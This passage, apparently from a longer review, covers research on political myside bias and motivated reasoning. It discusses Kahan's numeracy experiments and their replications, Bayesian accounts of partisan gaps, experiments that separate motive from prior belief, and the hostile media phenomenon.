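Fifty-nine per cent of participants got the problem wrong. In the skin cream versions, numeracy helped and politics made no difference. About three-quarters of the most numerate tenth answered correctly in those versions, but only 57 per cent did in the gun versions. The table compares highly numerate people (seven out of nine on the numeracy test) with less numerate people (three out of nine) who had the same politics. It gives a statistical model's estimates of how many percentage points more likely the highly numerate were to read the gun data correctly, with margins of error in brackets.

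| What the data showed | Liberal Democrats | Conservative Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The ban reduced crime | 32 points (±20) | 3 points (±16) |
| The ban increased crime | 11 points (±20) | 21 points (±16) |

Numeracy helped people mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. People whose side the data favoured were more likely to answer correctly than those on the other side, by 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 among the highly numerate. Kahan and colleagues think the gap was wider among the highly numerate because they did the full calculation only when the shortcut gave an unwelcome answer.

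Less numerate participants did much worse than numerate ones even when the correct answer was the one their party would like, so participants were not simply ticking that answer.

The increase in the gap is less certain than the gap itself. The increase was 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so it could have been as small as 4. Few people scored seven or more on the numeracy test. A tenth of the sample is about 110 people, which leaves fewer than 30 for each of the four versions and about 14 on each political side within each version. The model's estimates for these high scorers depend partly on everyone else's results.

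Some of the errors were unrelated to party. A person of average politics and numeracy was about 26 points more likely to read the gun data correctly when they showed that the ban increased crime than when they showed that it reduced crime. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people on both sides expected a ban to fail. A nonpartisan expectation can therefore distort how people read a table about as much as partisanship does.

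### Why a clever person might be more partisan

Kahan's explanation is based on how a belief affects the person who holds it. If a voter is wrong about whether gun bans reduce crime, her mistake harms nobody, because her one vote will not decide the law. But if she disagrees with her friends, colleagues or church about guns, she may lose their trust. It can therefore serve her interests to read evidence the way her group does, and skilled readers are better at this. Kahan calls such reasoning rational for the individual but disastrous for a country in which everyone does it. Her reasoning meets the instrumental standard of rationality but not the epistemic one.

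Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, reported a similar pattern in a study that did not use tables of numbers. He gave 1,750 American adults the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Liberals and conservatives did equally well, and the highest scorers showed the most ideologically motivated reasoning. The average score was only 0.65 out of 3, however, so this result too depends on a small group of high scorers.

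Kahan's theory would explain why well-informed partisans can be the hardest to persuade. It also implies that teaching people to reason better could increase political conflict over facts, which is one reason many researchers have tried to repeat his experiment.

Such a pattern could also arise because reflective people rely more on what they already believe about a topic, and liberals and conservatives believe different things. *Reasoning about climate change* cites correlational work in which the link between cognitive sophistication and partisan bias disappeared once the researchers took people's prior beliefs into account.

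### Repeating the experiment

In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand counted six failed independent replications, three with mixed results, and one success, which used an Australian sample. They classed *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) as mixed.

Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters replied that most of the failed replications used small samples of volunteers, who do not represent ordinary Americans. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether one of them, by Ballarini and Sloman, was a convincing replication. That study mainly tested a way to reduce bias.

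In a larger experiment, reported in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020) gave 1,202 online workers six tables each, on subjects that included gun control, climate change and the Obamacare health care law. Participants were more accurate when the correct answer suited their politics, but this advantage was the same regardless of their skill with numbers or the difficulty of the tables. If skill caused the bias, easy and hard tables should have produced different patterns.

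However, unlike Kahan's tables, these didn't mislead readers who took a shortcut. In the hard version of the skin cream problem, 25 patients who used the cream got better and 7 got worse, while 32 of those who didn't use it got better and 18 got worse. The cream worked, since 78 per cent of its users improved, against 64 per cent of the others. A reader who noticed only that 25 is more than 7 would also have reached the right answer. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this was an oversight. Their participants were also more numerate than Kahan's. If numerate people show the most bias only when a shortcut would mislead them, this experiment could have missed that effect.

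Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet these objections. They used Kahan's original numbers and checked with one of the original researchers that their source of participants was representative enough. In January 2022 they tested 2,355 Americans, about twice as many as in the original study, from a panel that a survey organisation had recruited to represent the whole population. Each participant read about one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

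People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy improved their accuracy by almost the same amount whether the answer suited them or not (the estimated effects were 0.111 and 0.110), so it made them neither more nor less partisan. Stanovich and West's work on students would suggest the same result, but this sample did not have the restricted range of a university.

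For gun control alone, the result was almost the reverse of Kahan's. People in the less numerate half were 19 points more accurate when the correct answer suited their views, compared with 2 points for the more numerate half. This difference could be due to chance, because only about 470 people read about guns, slightly fewer than the 550 or so in Kahan's gun versions. Taxes were the only topic on which the results leaned towards Kahan's prediction, and that could be chance too. The study's evidence is strongest when all five topics are combined, where the estimated change in bias with numeracy is close to zero and fairly precise.

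On some topics, there is no partisan gap for numeracy to widen. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 people read similar tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans were about equally accurate on all four topics, although these were among the most divisive in American politics at the time. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook likewise found less partisan disagreement than they expected over many contentious scientific issues, and that people who reasoned well tended to hold pro-science beliefs whatever their politics.

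### Reflection and the judging of news

Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind over bias*, used news messages, a more usual way to meet a political claim than a table. They asked 504 people in Britain to rate messages on political and non-political topics, collecting 4,963 ratings. They also measured cognitive reflection and inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response. Participants favoured messages that suited them, but this bias had at most a small association with either ability. On political topics, the data suggested that more reflective people were, if anything, slightly less biased, which is the opposite of Kahan's prediction. The results for inhibitory control were inconclusive. This single study cannot settle the question, but its main finding agrees with Stagnaro's.

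Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, separated accuracy from bias with the method they later used with Team Spain and Team Greece. In one study, 274 Democrats and Republicans judged whether 80 political headlines were true. In another, 222 people for or against COVID-19 vaccines judged statements about the vaccines. All participants had first completed a long series of personality and reasoning tests. The table shows how three of those tests correlated with accuracy and with myside bias, which here means the extra readiness to accept statements that suited one's own side.

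| | Accuracy, politics | Accuracy, vaccines | Myside bias, politics | Myside bias, vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.11 | −0.12 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.13 | −0.12 |
| Intellectual humility | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

None of the 15 traits that Hubeny and colleagues measured reliably predicted myside bias, including the ten they had expected to, such as self-esteem, neuroticism and narcissism. Reflective people were clearly better at spotting false claims, but reflectiveness correlated only weakly with bias, and the correlation changed direction between the two studies. Chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.12 in samples of this size.

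This helps explain why people often credit intelligence with reducing bias. A reflective Democrat believes fewer false stories than an unreflective one, including stories that flatter Democrats, but she still requires less evidence for those stories than for stories that flatter Republicans.

### Open-minded thinking

Actively open-minded thinking is the habit of looking for evidence against one's own view, tolerating uncertainty and waiting for the evidence before deciding. Researchers measure it with a questionnaire, asking for example whether people should consider evidence that goes against their beliefs. High scorers do better on many reasoning problems and are less likely to believe in superstitions or conspiracy theories. Some psychologists define the trait as a set of habits for avoiding myside bias, so it ought to predict that bias better than any other trait.

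People who scored high on open-minded thinking showed about as much myside bias as low scorers, both in Stanovich and Toplak's experiments and in those of other laboratories. Stanovich and Toplak call this a paradox. In one study high scorers did worse, with open-minded liberals and conservatives disagreeing more about climate change than other liberals and conservatives did, but a later study did not find this.

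Part of the problem may be the questionnaire. Respondents say whether they would revise a belief in light of new evidence, but they choose which belief to think of. Someone who imagines changing her mind about Coke and Pepsi can honestly say yes, but she might answer differently about her vote in the last election. Religious people are more likely to think of their faith, which is much harder to revise, so they score lower. The questionnaire may therefore measure open-mindedness about beliefs that people don't much mind being wrong about.

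Stanovich and Toplak suggest two other reasons. In many myside experiments, nothing alerts participants to a conflict between their opinion and the evidence, so even an open-minded person isn't prompted to set her opinion aside. Or she may notice the conflict but hold her opinion too strongly to set it aside. If people don't notice the conflict, showing them both versions of a case should make open-minded thinkers less biased than others, but if their convictions are too strong, it should make little difference.

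Some evidence suggests that open-minded thinkers resist claims that flatter their side. Stanovich and Toplak surveyed 682 American adults, as Dolan reports in *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology* (2026). They wrote nine dubious statements to appeal to liberals, such as the claim that prestigious universities conspire to keep out minority students. Liberals tended to agree with the statements. Open-minded thinkers are more often liberal than conservative, yet they tended to reject them. The survey had no matching statements written to appeal to conservatives, so it cannot show whether open-minded people apply one standard to both sides or are just harder to convince of anything.

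### Intellectual humility

Intellectual humility is the recognition that one's own beliefs might be wrong. Shauna Bowes and colleagues measured it in 975 people, then gave them several tasks that varied only the party, as Dolan reported in *Greater intellectual humility is associated with reduced political myside bias* (2022). In one, a Democratic and a Republican candidate had both reversed their position on an issue, and participants judged whether each was guilty of "flip-flopping". In another, both candidates had accidentally made false statements during a debate, and participants judged whether each mistake was forgivable. Intellectually humbler people rated the two candidates more similarly.

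Participants also awarded a $30,000 scholarship to either the president of the Young Democrats or the president of the Young Republicans. The student from the party the participant opposed always had better grades, and humbler people were more likely to choose that student. The link between humility and fairness was about the same for Democrats and Republicans. It also held among people with strong convictions, although the sample did not include political extremists.

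Yet Han and colleagues found more myside bias in people high in humility, open-minded thinking and need for cognition (the enjoyment of hard thinking). The two teams were probably measuring different things, which would explain why their findings seem to contradict each other.

The gap between two ratings can grow while both ratings become more accurate. Suppose an argument for gun control and an argument against it both deserve 8 out of 10. A careless supporter of gun control gives them 5 and 4, a gap of 1. A thoughtful supporter gives them 8 and 6. Her gap is twice as large, but both her ratings are closer to the correct one. She may have thought about the issue for years and so recognise a good argument for her side. If she gave the opposing argument 3 instead, she would be more biased and also rate that argument less accurately than the careless supporter does. The greater accuracy that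 Han and colleagues found was for own-side arguments, so it fits either case.

Accuracy of this kind could not have widened the gap in Bowes's tasks, because careful earlier thought gives a Democrat no reason to judge a Republican's slip of the tongue more harshly than a Democrat's. A humble person who applies one standard will show a smaller gap on these tasks, but may show a larger one when judging the merits of arguments.

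Bowes's participants also saw both candidates, which made it obvious that the researchers were interested in fairness. People who describe themselves as humble may care more about appearing fair, or may be better at correcting themselves once they notice an inconsistency. Neither would help in a between-subjects test, where each person reads about only one candidate, so it is an open question whether humble people would still be fairer there.

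Hubeny and colleagues' results suggest that any general effect of humility on bias is small. Humbler people showed slightly less bias for political headlines (a correlation of −0.17 after controlling for party), but there was no reliable link for statements about vaccines.

### Convictions or people

Researchers may have failed to find a type of person prone to myside bias because no such type exists. According to *The Elusive Search for Individual Differences in Myside Thinking* (2022), someone who is very biased on one issue is not especially likely to be biased on an unrelated one. A person might judge evidence on immigration unfairly and evidence on nuclear power quite fairly because she has a conviction only about immigration. A test of her general character would then not predict her bias well. Stanovich and Toplak propose studying beliefs instead, since some beliefs seem to provoke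 much more bias than others in almost everyone who holds them.

Hubeny and colleagues' data partly support this. Within one topic, people who favoured their own side more on one half of the headlines also tended to do so on the other half. General traits did not explain these consistent differences between people. The same may hold for countries, so an American who excuses anything his own government does might be even-handed about Spain and Greece. To find out, researchers would have to give the same people swap tests on several pairs of countries, which neither the between-subjects car experiments nor the Cold War questionnaires did.

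## Tests of motive against prior belief

People with a strong political belief usually both think it is true and want it to be true, and either could make them judge evidence unevenly. Researchers who describe the gap in a swap test as motivated reasoning think the wish explains it, while their critics reply that the belief would produce the same gap without any wish. Several teams have tried to settle the matter with experiments that give people a reason to want a particular conclusion but no difference in prior belief.

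### What the motivated-reasoning account claims

The standard account of motivated reasoning comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who argued in 1990 that people are more likely to reach conclusions they want to reach. As Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) explain in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, she distinguished accuracy goals, the desire to get the right answer, from directional goals, the desire for a particular answer. A person can have both at once, and psychologists usually call reasoning motivated only when the directional goal is stronger.

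If motive causes myside bias, two people with the same information and beliefs, who differ only in what they would like to be true, will judge new evidence differently. Their wishes could affect what they remember, what they choose to read or how they evaluate it, and most experiments study evaluation. People may apply different rules to welcome and unwelcome evidence, for instance by comparing a politician they like with other politicians and one they dislike with an ideal. Or they may examine unwelcome evidence more closely until they find a flaw, which is how Kahan explained his results on numeracy.

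People's wishes only partly determine what they believe. Hutmacher and colleagues note that people want to feel objective, so they need some justification for the conclusion they prefer, and enough contrary evidence can change their minds. Everyday life also corrects some beliefs quickly. A man gains little from thinking he is a gifted runner if his next race will prove him wrong. We should therefore expect wishes to have the strongest effects where the evidence is ambiguous and being wrong has no consequences, as in most survey questions about foreign countries.

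### How beliefs alone can produce the gap

The rival account needs only Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gave a claim before she saw the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability if it is false.

Suppose Kari, a Norwegian, and Jón, an Icelander, both think there is a 50 per cent chance that the cod stock has collapsed. Neither cares who gets to fish. A Norwegian institute then publishes a survey. Kari thinks the institute gets the answer right 90 per cent of the time. Jón agrees that it would report a real collapse 90 per cent of the time. But he has read that it once exaggerated a shortage to keep foreign boats out, and he thinks it would report a collapse 60 per cent of the time even if the stock were healthy.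 The table shows how likely each should then think the survey's finding is to be true.

| Survey's finding | Kari | Jón |
|---|---|---|
| The stock has collapsed | 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so 90% | 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so 60% |
| The stock is healthy | 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so 90% | 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, so 80% |

Jón believes the institute more readily when its finding would keep Icelandic boats at sea. In an experiment he would seem to be protecting his own fleet, although he has no stake in the matter. He may be wrong about the institute, and the newspaper that told him about the scandal may have had its own motive, but he reasoned soundly from what he believed.

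Two people who trusted a study equally beforehand can also disagree about it once they see the result, because a result that surprises one of them gives that person reason to doubt the study. Suppose Ola and Ingrid both think there is an even chance that a survey is sound. A sound survey gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and an unsound one is right half the time. Ola is 90 per cent sure that the stock has collapsed, and Ingrid thinks the chance is only 10 per cent. The survey finds a collapse. Ola expected a sound survey to find one with probability 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while for Ingrid the probability was 0.18. After reading the result, Ola should think the survey is sound with probability 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.5), or 62 per cent, and Ingrid should put it at 26 per cent.

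Yet both should multiply their odds that the cod stock has collapsed by the same factor. Averaging over sound and unsound surveys, a finding of collapse has a probability of 0.7 if the stock has collapsed and 0.3 if it hasn't, so the factor is about 2.3. This raises Ola's belief in a collapse from 90 to 95 per cent and Ingrid's from 10 to 21. Many experiments, including the classic one on the death penalty, ask people how good a study is, but two unbiased people with different prior beliefs should disagree about that.

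Measuring how far beliefs move can mislead, because two parties can move apart after reading the same study even when nobody gives it a biased weight. Kahan (2016) shows this in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*. He imagines three Democrats and three Republicans who read a study on whether humans are the main cause of global warming, and who all agree that it deserves a likelihood ratio of 3. One Democrat goes from 33 to 60 per cent and so changes sides, while one Republican goes from 1 per cent to only 3. The other two Republicans had already taken the study into account, so they rightly stay where they were. The share of Democrats who think humans are responsible rises from two-thirds to all of them, and the share of Republicans stays at one-third.

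### Where the weight of the evidence comes from

Kahan separates the possibilities by asking how a person arrives at the likelihood ratio. Someone who wants the truth sets it using criteria that don't depend on her prior beliefs, such as the quality of the method. Someone with confirmation bias derives it from those beliefs. In Kahan's example, a man who is sure that humans are not changing the climate learns that the US National Academy of Sciences disagrees, and concludes that its members have no expertise on the subject. He has not broken Bayes' rule, which does not specify how to set the likelihood ratio, but no evidence could correct him. Ingrid also doubted an unwelcome finding, but she still moved from 10 to 21 per cent.

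In politically motivated reasoning, as Kahan defines it, the weight a person gives new evidence (its likelihood ratio) depends on what she would gain or lose in her group by believing it. This looks just like confirmation bias, because loyalty to the group shaped her earlier beliefs as well as her response to the new evidence. Researchers should be able to tell the two apart by changing only what the evidence means for the group. Kahan and co-authors did this with evidence about global warming. People with strong pro-market values found the evidence much more convincing after they read about geoengineering, a technical remedy that would not require limits on industry. People with anti-market values found it less convincing after reading about geoengineering than after reading about the need for stricter emission limits.

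Prior beliefs about the climate don't explain that result, since a possible remedy has no bearing on whether the planet is warming. Trust might explain part of it. A pro-market reader may suspect that an article calling for emission limits comes from activists who exaggerate the danger, but not suspect this of an article on geoengineering.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, raise the same objection to the two most common designs. In one, researchers reverse a study's result, as in the death penalty experiment. In the other, they change which party supports a policy, as Cohen did with welfare. Either design can show that motive affects reasoning only if the version a person reads influences her answer through motive alone, a condition called excludability. But reversing a result also changes whether it fits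 what she already believed, and a party's name also gives her information about the policy. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem because the two versions still differ in more than one way, even when the two groups of readers are alike.

The objection applies to most of the swap tests described so far, including the one about the Ford Explorer. It also applies to the design that Kahan recommends, which keeps the evidence the same and changes only whose identity it threatens. His best example is the protest film, but a viewer who honestly believes that protesters at abortion clinics tend to block doorways has a reason to interpret an unclear shot as showing them doing so.

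Researchers can also try to measure belief and desire separately. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto, who asked participants whether a policy worked and whether they supported it. The participants then rated the methods of an invented study, and some participants did so without knowing its results. Both beliefs and desires contributed to biased ratings. But two survey questions cannot show whether a person says a policy works because she supports it or supports it because she thinks it works. The experiments below avoid this difficulty by assigning people to a side, or by choosing a question on which their prior beliefs cancel out.

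### Learning one's side before or after the evidence

If a wish distorts how people take in evidence, it should bias their judgment more when they have the wish while reading than when they acquire it afterwards. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) tested this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, and the economist David Autor (2006) describes their procedure in a lecture, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One participant in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both guessed how much the judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and both said what settlement a neutral person would think fair.

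The pair then had half an hour to settle. The driver started with $10 and paid the motorcyclist $1 for every $10,000 in the settlement. Each failed round of bidding cost each of them 50 cents in legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's real award of $30,560 applied and each paid $2.50 in fees, so together they lost half of the original $10.

Some of the 94 pairs learned their roles before they read the testimony. The others learned them after they had read it and made their guesses, just before negotiating. Of the pairs who learned their roles first, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of those who learned them last. The timing made no further difference once the analysis accounted for how far apart the two sides' guesses were. Knowing one's role early apparently prevented agreement by pushing the guesses apart.

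The participants did not choose their roles and both sides read the same pages, so neither prior opinions about motorcyclists nor different information can explain the result. Hard bargaining can't explain it either, because people who learned their roles late had just as much to gain from a good settlement. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of the information. But that could happen without any wish to favor one's own side. A reader who knows that she is the driver may picture the accident from the driver's seat and never consider how it looked from the motorcycle, which would be a failure of perspective-taking.

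*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory, with results largely in line with the original.

### News about one's own best guess

Ola and Ingrid each leaned one way on the cod, so a survey's finding also gave them evidence about whether the survey was sound. Someone who thought either finding equally likely would learn nothing about the survey's soundness from its result. To test for motive, Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, finds the value that each participant thinks the true answer is equally likely to be above or below.

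In one experiment, participants guessed the numerical answers to factual questions, choosing a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. One question gave the American murder and manslaughter rate in 2008, 54 per million people, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Participants then received a message that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their guess. The message came either from True News, which was always right, or from Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants estimated the chance that it came from True News.

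Since the participant thinks that "higher" and "lower" are equally likely to be true, she should expect each message half the time from either source. If p is her starting probability that the source is True News, then

P(True News | "higher") = (p × ½) / (p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½) = p

and the same is true for "lower". The message should not change her estimate at all. A Republican who would like the murder rate to have risen under Obama may nevertheless trust "higher" more than "lower". Thaler represents this by adding a term for the wish to Bayes' rule:

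log-odds of True News = log-odds of p + φ × (appeal of the message)

Here φ measures how susceptible the person is, and a φ of zero gives the ordinary rule.

Thaler ran the experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in June 2018 and kept the 987 participants who passed his attention checks. Nine questions concerned political subjects such as crime, refugees, guns and climate change. People thought a message was 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News when it suited their party (standard error 0.6). The gap appeared on eight of the nine subjects and was larger among stronger partisans. People's trust in messages about neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between, so they both overtrusted welcome messages and undertrusted unwelcome ones. A preregistered replication a year later confirmed the results.

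The effect is moderate. Average trust was 57 per cent, so a gap of 9 points means roughly 62 per cent for a welcome message and 53 for an unwelcome one. The wish shifted the odds about as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.45 would, slightly less than the weight Jón gave to a survey he distrusted.

The two sources were abstract and had no history, so participants could not have had different experiences of them. The choice of message also rules out prior belief, provided that people reported their true halfway point. Thaler checked several ways in which they might not have. The bias was about the same among people whose ranges were symmetrical around their guess, so misunderstanding the instruction is unlikely to explain it. Some people might have said they trusted partisan messages only to show support for their party. But when half of the participants could guess again for money,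 they were more likely to change their guess in the direction of the message if it suited their party. Others might have given a hasty first guess and then recalled their real, more partisan opinion when they saw the message. Thaler found no difference in how long participants spent on the two kinds of message, but this is only indirect evidence against that explanation.

Kahan rejects Mechanical Turk samples for this kind of research because conservatives who work there may differ from other conservatives. Thaler's sample did lean left, with 627 people who preferred the Democratic Party and 270 who preferred the Republican Party. A bigger limitation is that the experiment's news is unlike real news, which comes from sources people know and contains information that should change their beliefs. The experiment therefore shows that wanting something to be true can affect whether people trust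 news about it, but not how much of an ordinary partisan gap this effect produces.

### Sides assigned at random

The experiment with Team Spain and Team Greece addresses the same dispute by assigning sides at random. It measured how readily people accept claims. When the sides are Democrats and Republicans, that measure is open to the Bayesian objection. If Democrats hear more true stories that reflect well on Democrats, they should accept the next one more readily, even without a partisan motive.

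Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski ran two experiments with 1,411 people in total and found the bias even though the randomly assigned teams did not differ in prior knowledge. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, Hubeny reasons that a bias that remains after differences in belief are removed is probably motivational.

The bias in this experiment is probably motivational, but a belief rather than a wish could also explain it. Participants thought that a personality quiz had matched them to a country, so a person with a good opinion of herself might infer that a country full of people like her must be impressive too. That would be a weak basis for deciding whether Spain has more Nobel laureates than Greece. The experiment also cannot show how much of the usual partisan gap is motivational, since being matched to a country for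 a few minutes creates a much weaker attachment than decades as a Democrat, and real Democrats and Republicans know different things.

### Taking a side or having to argue for one

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, wanted a test as strict as Thaler's that used real political information. Their test relies on Bayes' rule, under which the order of information makes no difference. Multiplying the odds by 3 and then by 2 gives the same result as multiplying by 2 and then by 3. This holds even when one piece of information changes how a person should interpret the other, as long as she sees both. But if a party's endorsement creates a wish to like a policy, people who see the endorsement before the arguments should read the arguments in a more partisan way.

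Researchers recruited 1,500 Democrats and Republicans online and showed each participant six real proposals from recent state ballots, including a 2024 proposal to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. All six had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully name either two Democratic supporters and two Republican opponents or the reverse. Participants also read a short argument for or against each proposal, either before or after the endorsements.

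People were about 12 points more likely to say they would vote for the proposal when their own party's politicians supported it. A favourable argument, compared with an unfavourable one, added only about 5.5 points. People also rated arguments that agreed with their initial opinion about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. Seeing the endorsement first did not increase its influence. The estimated difference was −0.8 points, and the margin of error excludes a difference much above +1. Nor did people remember welcome arguments better when they had already seen the endorsement. These order and memory results count against motivated reasoning, which many researchers would infer from the other findings.

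Little and Nunnari conclude that people treated the endorsement as information. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* reports two large experiments that fit this conclusion. Details about a policy weakened the influence of party labels, but effortful thinking alone did not. People who treat a label as information should rely on it less when they have other evidence about the policy. If the label worked by suppressing thought, making people think harder should have weakened its influence.

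In their second study, Little and Nunnari removed the parties and gave people a side to argue. Another 1,500 participants each considered three of the proposals. For each one, they read four short pieces of information and wrote an argument for or against it, with a bonus for persuasiveness. Little and Nunnari randomly chose which side they argued and whether they learned it before or after reading. Participants who learned their side after reading were 7.1 points more likely to support a proposal if they had argued for it than if they had argued against it. The gap was 4.7 points larger, or nearly 12 points, for those who learned their side before reading.

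The 7.1 points could come just from writing a one-sided argument, since people who search for reasons may convince themselves. The extra 4.7 points must have arisen while participants were reading. They reported their opinions after each piece of information, and those who knew they would argue for the proposal drifted towards it as they read. Little and Nunnari estimate that this drift accounts for about half of the extra effect. As in the lawsuit experiment, sides were assigned at random, so neither prior belief nor trust in a source can explain the difference.

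The null result for party endorsements is harder to interpret than the positive result for arguing. An order effect appears only if people don't reconsider what they read earlier. The test would miss the motivated reasoning of someone who reads an argument, learns that her party opposes the proposal and then decides that the argument was weak. The parties also had no settled position on these proposals, which made the random endorsements possible. Thaler found his partisan gap on subjects such as guns and climate change, where people had already wanted a particular answer for years. The two results are compatible if a wish takes time or effort to form and a party's endorsement in a ballot guide seldom creates one.

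The order test would suit the experiment on dangerous cars. Researchers could describe the crash statistics, ask how strong the evidence is, and only then reveal whether the car is German or American. If Americans who learned the nationality at the start were more lenient towards the Explorer than those who learned it at the end, knowledge of German and American cars could not explain the difference, because both groups would have that knowledge when they gave their verdicts.

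### Learning and persuading, from age five

Little and Nunnari suggest that the need to argue creates the bias more reliably than party loyalty does. Similarly, the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning exists mainly to justify ourselves to others and to evaluate what others tell us, which would make people biased when they produce reasons for an audience. In *The Lifespan Development of Biased Information-Seeking*, Özkan and Ronfard tested people of very different ages to see whether the bias already appears while people are gathering evidence.

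One study tested 480 English speakers in Canada, 80 in each of six age groups: 5, 8, 11, 14, 18 to 24, and 25 to 55. Participants guessed which of two paths a character had taken to a city. They then saw eight envelopes, four about each path, half marked as containing good news about the path and half bad news. They could open between one and seven. Some participants only had to find out whether they had guessed correctly, while others knew they would have to convince another player afterwards. The score was the share of opened envelopes that favoured their choice, meaning good news about their own path or bad news about the other. Someone who opened six envelopes, four of them favourable, would score 0.67, and someone with no preference would average 0.5.

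People showed a bias only when they expected to have to convince someone, and this was already true at age five. The bias grew with age in that condition, but not among those who only wanted to learn the answer. Older participants were less likely to choose only good news about their own path, and more likely to look for bad news about the other one. *Inside the Belief Bubble* (Naveed, 2026), an article on the published study, quotes Özkan as saying that people are biased "even after making an uninformed prediction".

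Participants had no prior knowledge of the paths, so prior belief is not a plausible cause of their preference for favourable envelopes. But choosing favourable envelopes is also sensible for someone who has to win an argument, just as an essay in favour of a voters' lottery may properly give more reasons for it. The experiment measured what participants looked for, not whether they came to believe the wrong thing. A participant could have collected one-sided evidence and remained unsure of her path.

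A study that Joshua Confer and colleagues presented at the same symposium did measure belief. In two experiments with a total of 138 children aged four to six, they asked simple questions, such as whether a zoo had more elephants or more lions. All the children heard what two groups thought, but only some belonged to one of the groups. In the first experiment, the early evidence favoured the child's own group, and the full set favoured the other. Children who belonged to a group stopped looking sooner, and they reached the right answer less than half as often as children who did not. In the second experiment, after seeing two pieces of evidence against their belief, group members were less than half as likely as the other children to change their minds.

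Both sets of children had heard the same opinions and could inspect the same evidence, so their knowledge of zoos cannot explain the difference. A child may still have thought that members of her own group were more likely to be right, just as Jón thought less of a Norwegian institute. If so, she formed that opinion within minutes of joining, with no evidence except that the group was hers.

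## Experiments that try to reduce the bias

A Norwegian could judge the two fishing closures differently just because she never thought of the Icelandic crews. On this account, myside bias is a failure of perspective-taking, or working out how a matter looks from another person's or group's position. If this is right, reminding people of the other side's view should shrink the gap, even if the reminder contains no new facts and gives them no reason to want a different answer. Oskamp and Hartry's students became more neutral after receiving information on both sides, which is an early hint of this effect.

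The psychologist Lee Ross and his colleagues explain why people might never think to look from the other side with what they call naive realism, the assumption that one sees things as they are and that any open-minded person would see them the same way. Someone who assumes this has no reason to wonder how the matter looks to an Icelander, and would naturally put an Icelander's disagreement down to bias.

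### Two audiences for one broadcast

In September 1982, militiamen killed civilians in the Beirut refugee camps of Sabra and Chatilla, just after the Israeli army had moved into the west of the city. Much of the American television coverage was about how far Israel was responsible. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students the same six news segments from that coverage, 36 minutes in total, and then asked them questions about the segments. The researchers had recruited some of the students from pro-Israeli and pro-Arab student associations.

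| | Pro-Israeli (68 students) | Neutral (49) | Pro-Arab (27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each side thought the programmes favoured the other. This seems to contradict the death penalty experiment, in which students found support for their own side in mixed evidence. Vallone and colleagues argue that both results come from the same habit of accepting welcome evidence and criticising the rest. After years of this, a person becomes convinced that the facts overwhelmingly favour her side, so a report that gives both sides equal weight looks slanted to her.

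That reaction is reasonable given what each side believed. On average, the pro-Israeli students assigned Israel 22 per cent of the responsibility for the massacre and the pro-Arab students assigned it 57 per cent, so they could not have agreed on what fair coverage would look like. But they also disagreed about what was in the programmes. The pro-Arab students thought 42 per cent of the references to Israel were favourable, while the pro-Israeli students thought 16 per cent were, and their beliefs about blame don't explain that difference. The groups' judgements of bias still differed after Vallone and colleagues adjusted for these differences in perceived content, so different standards of fairness and different perceptions of the programmes both seem to have contributed.

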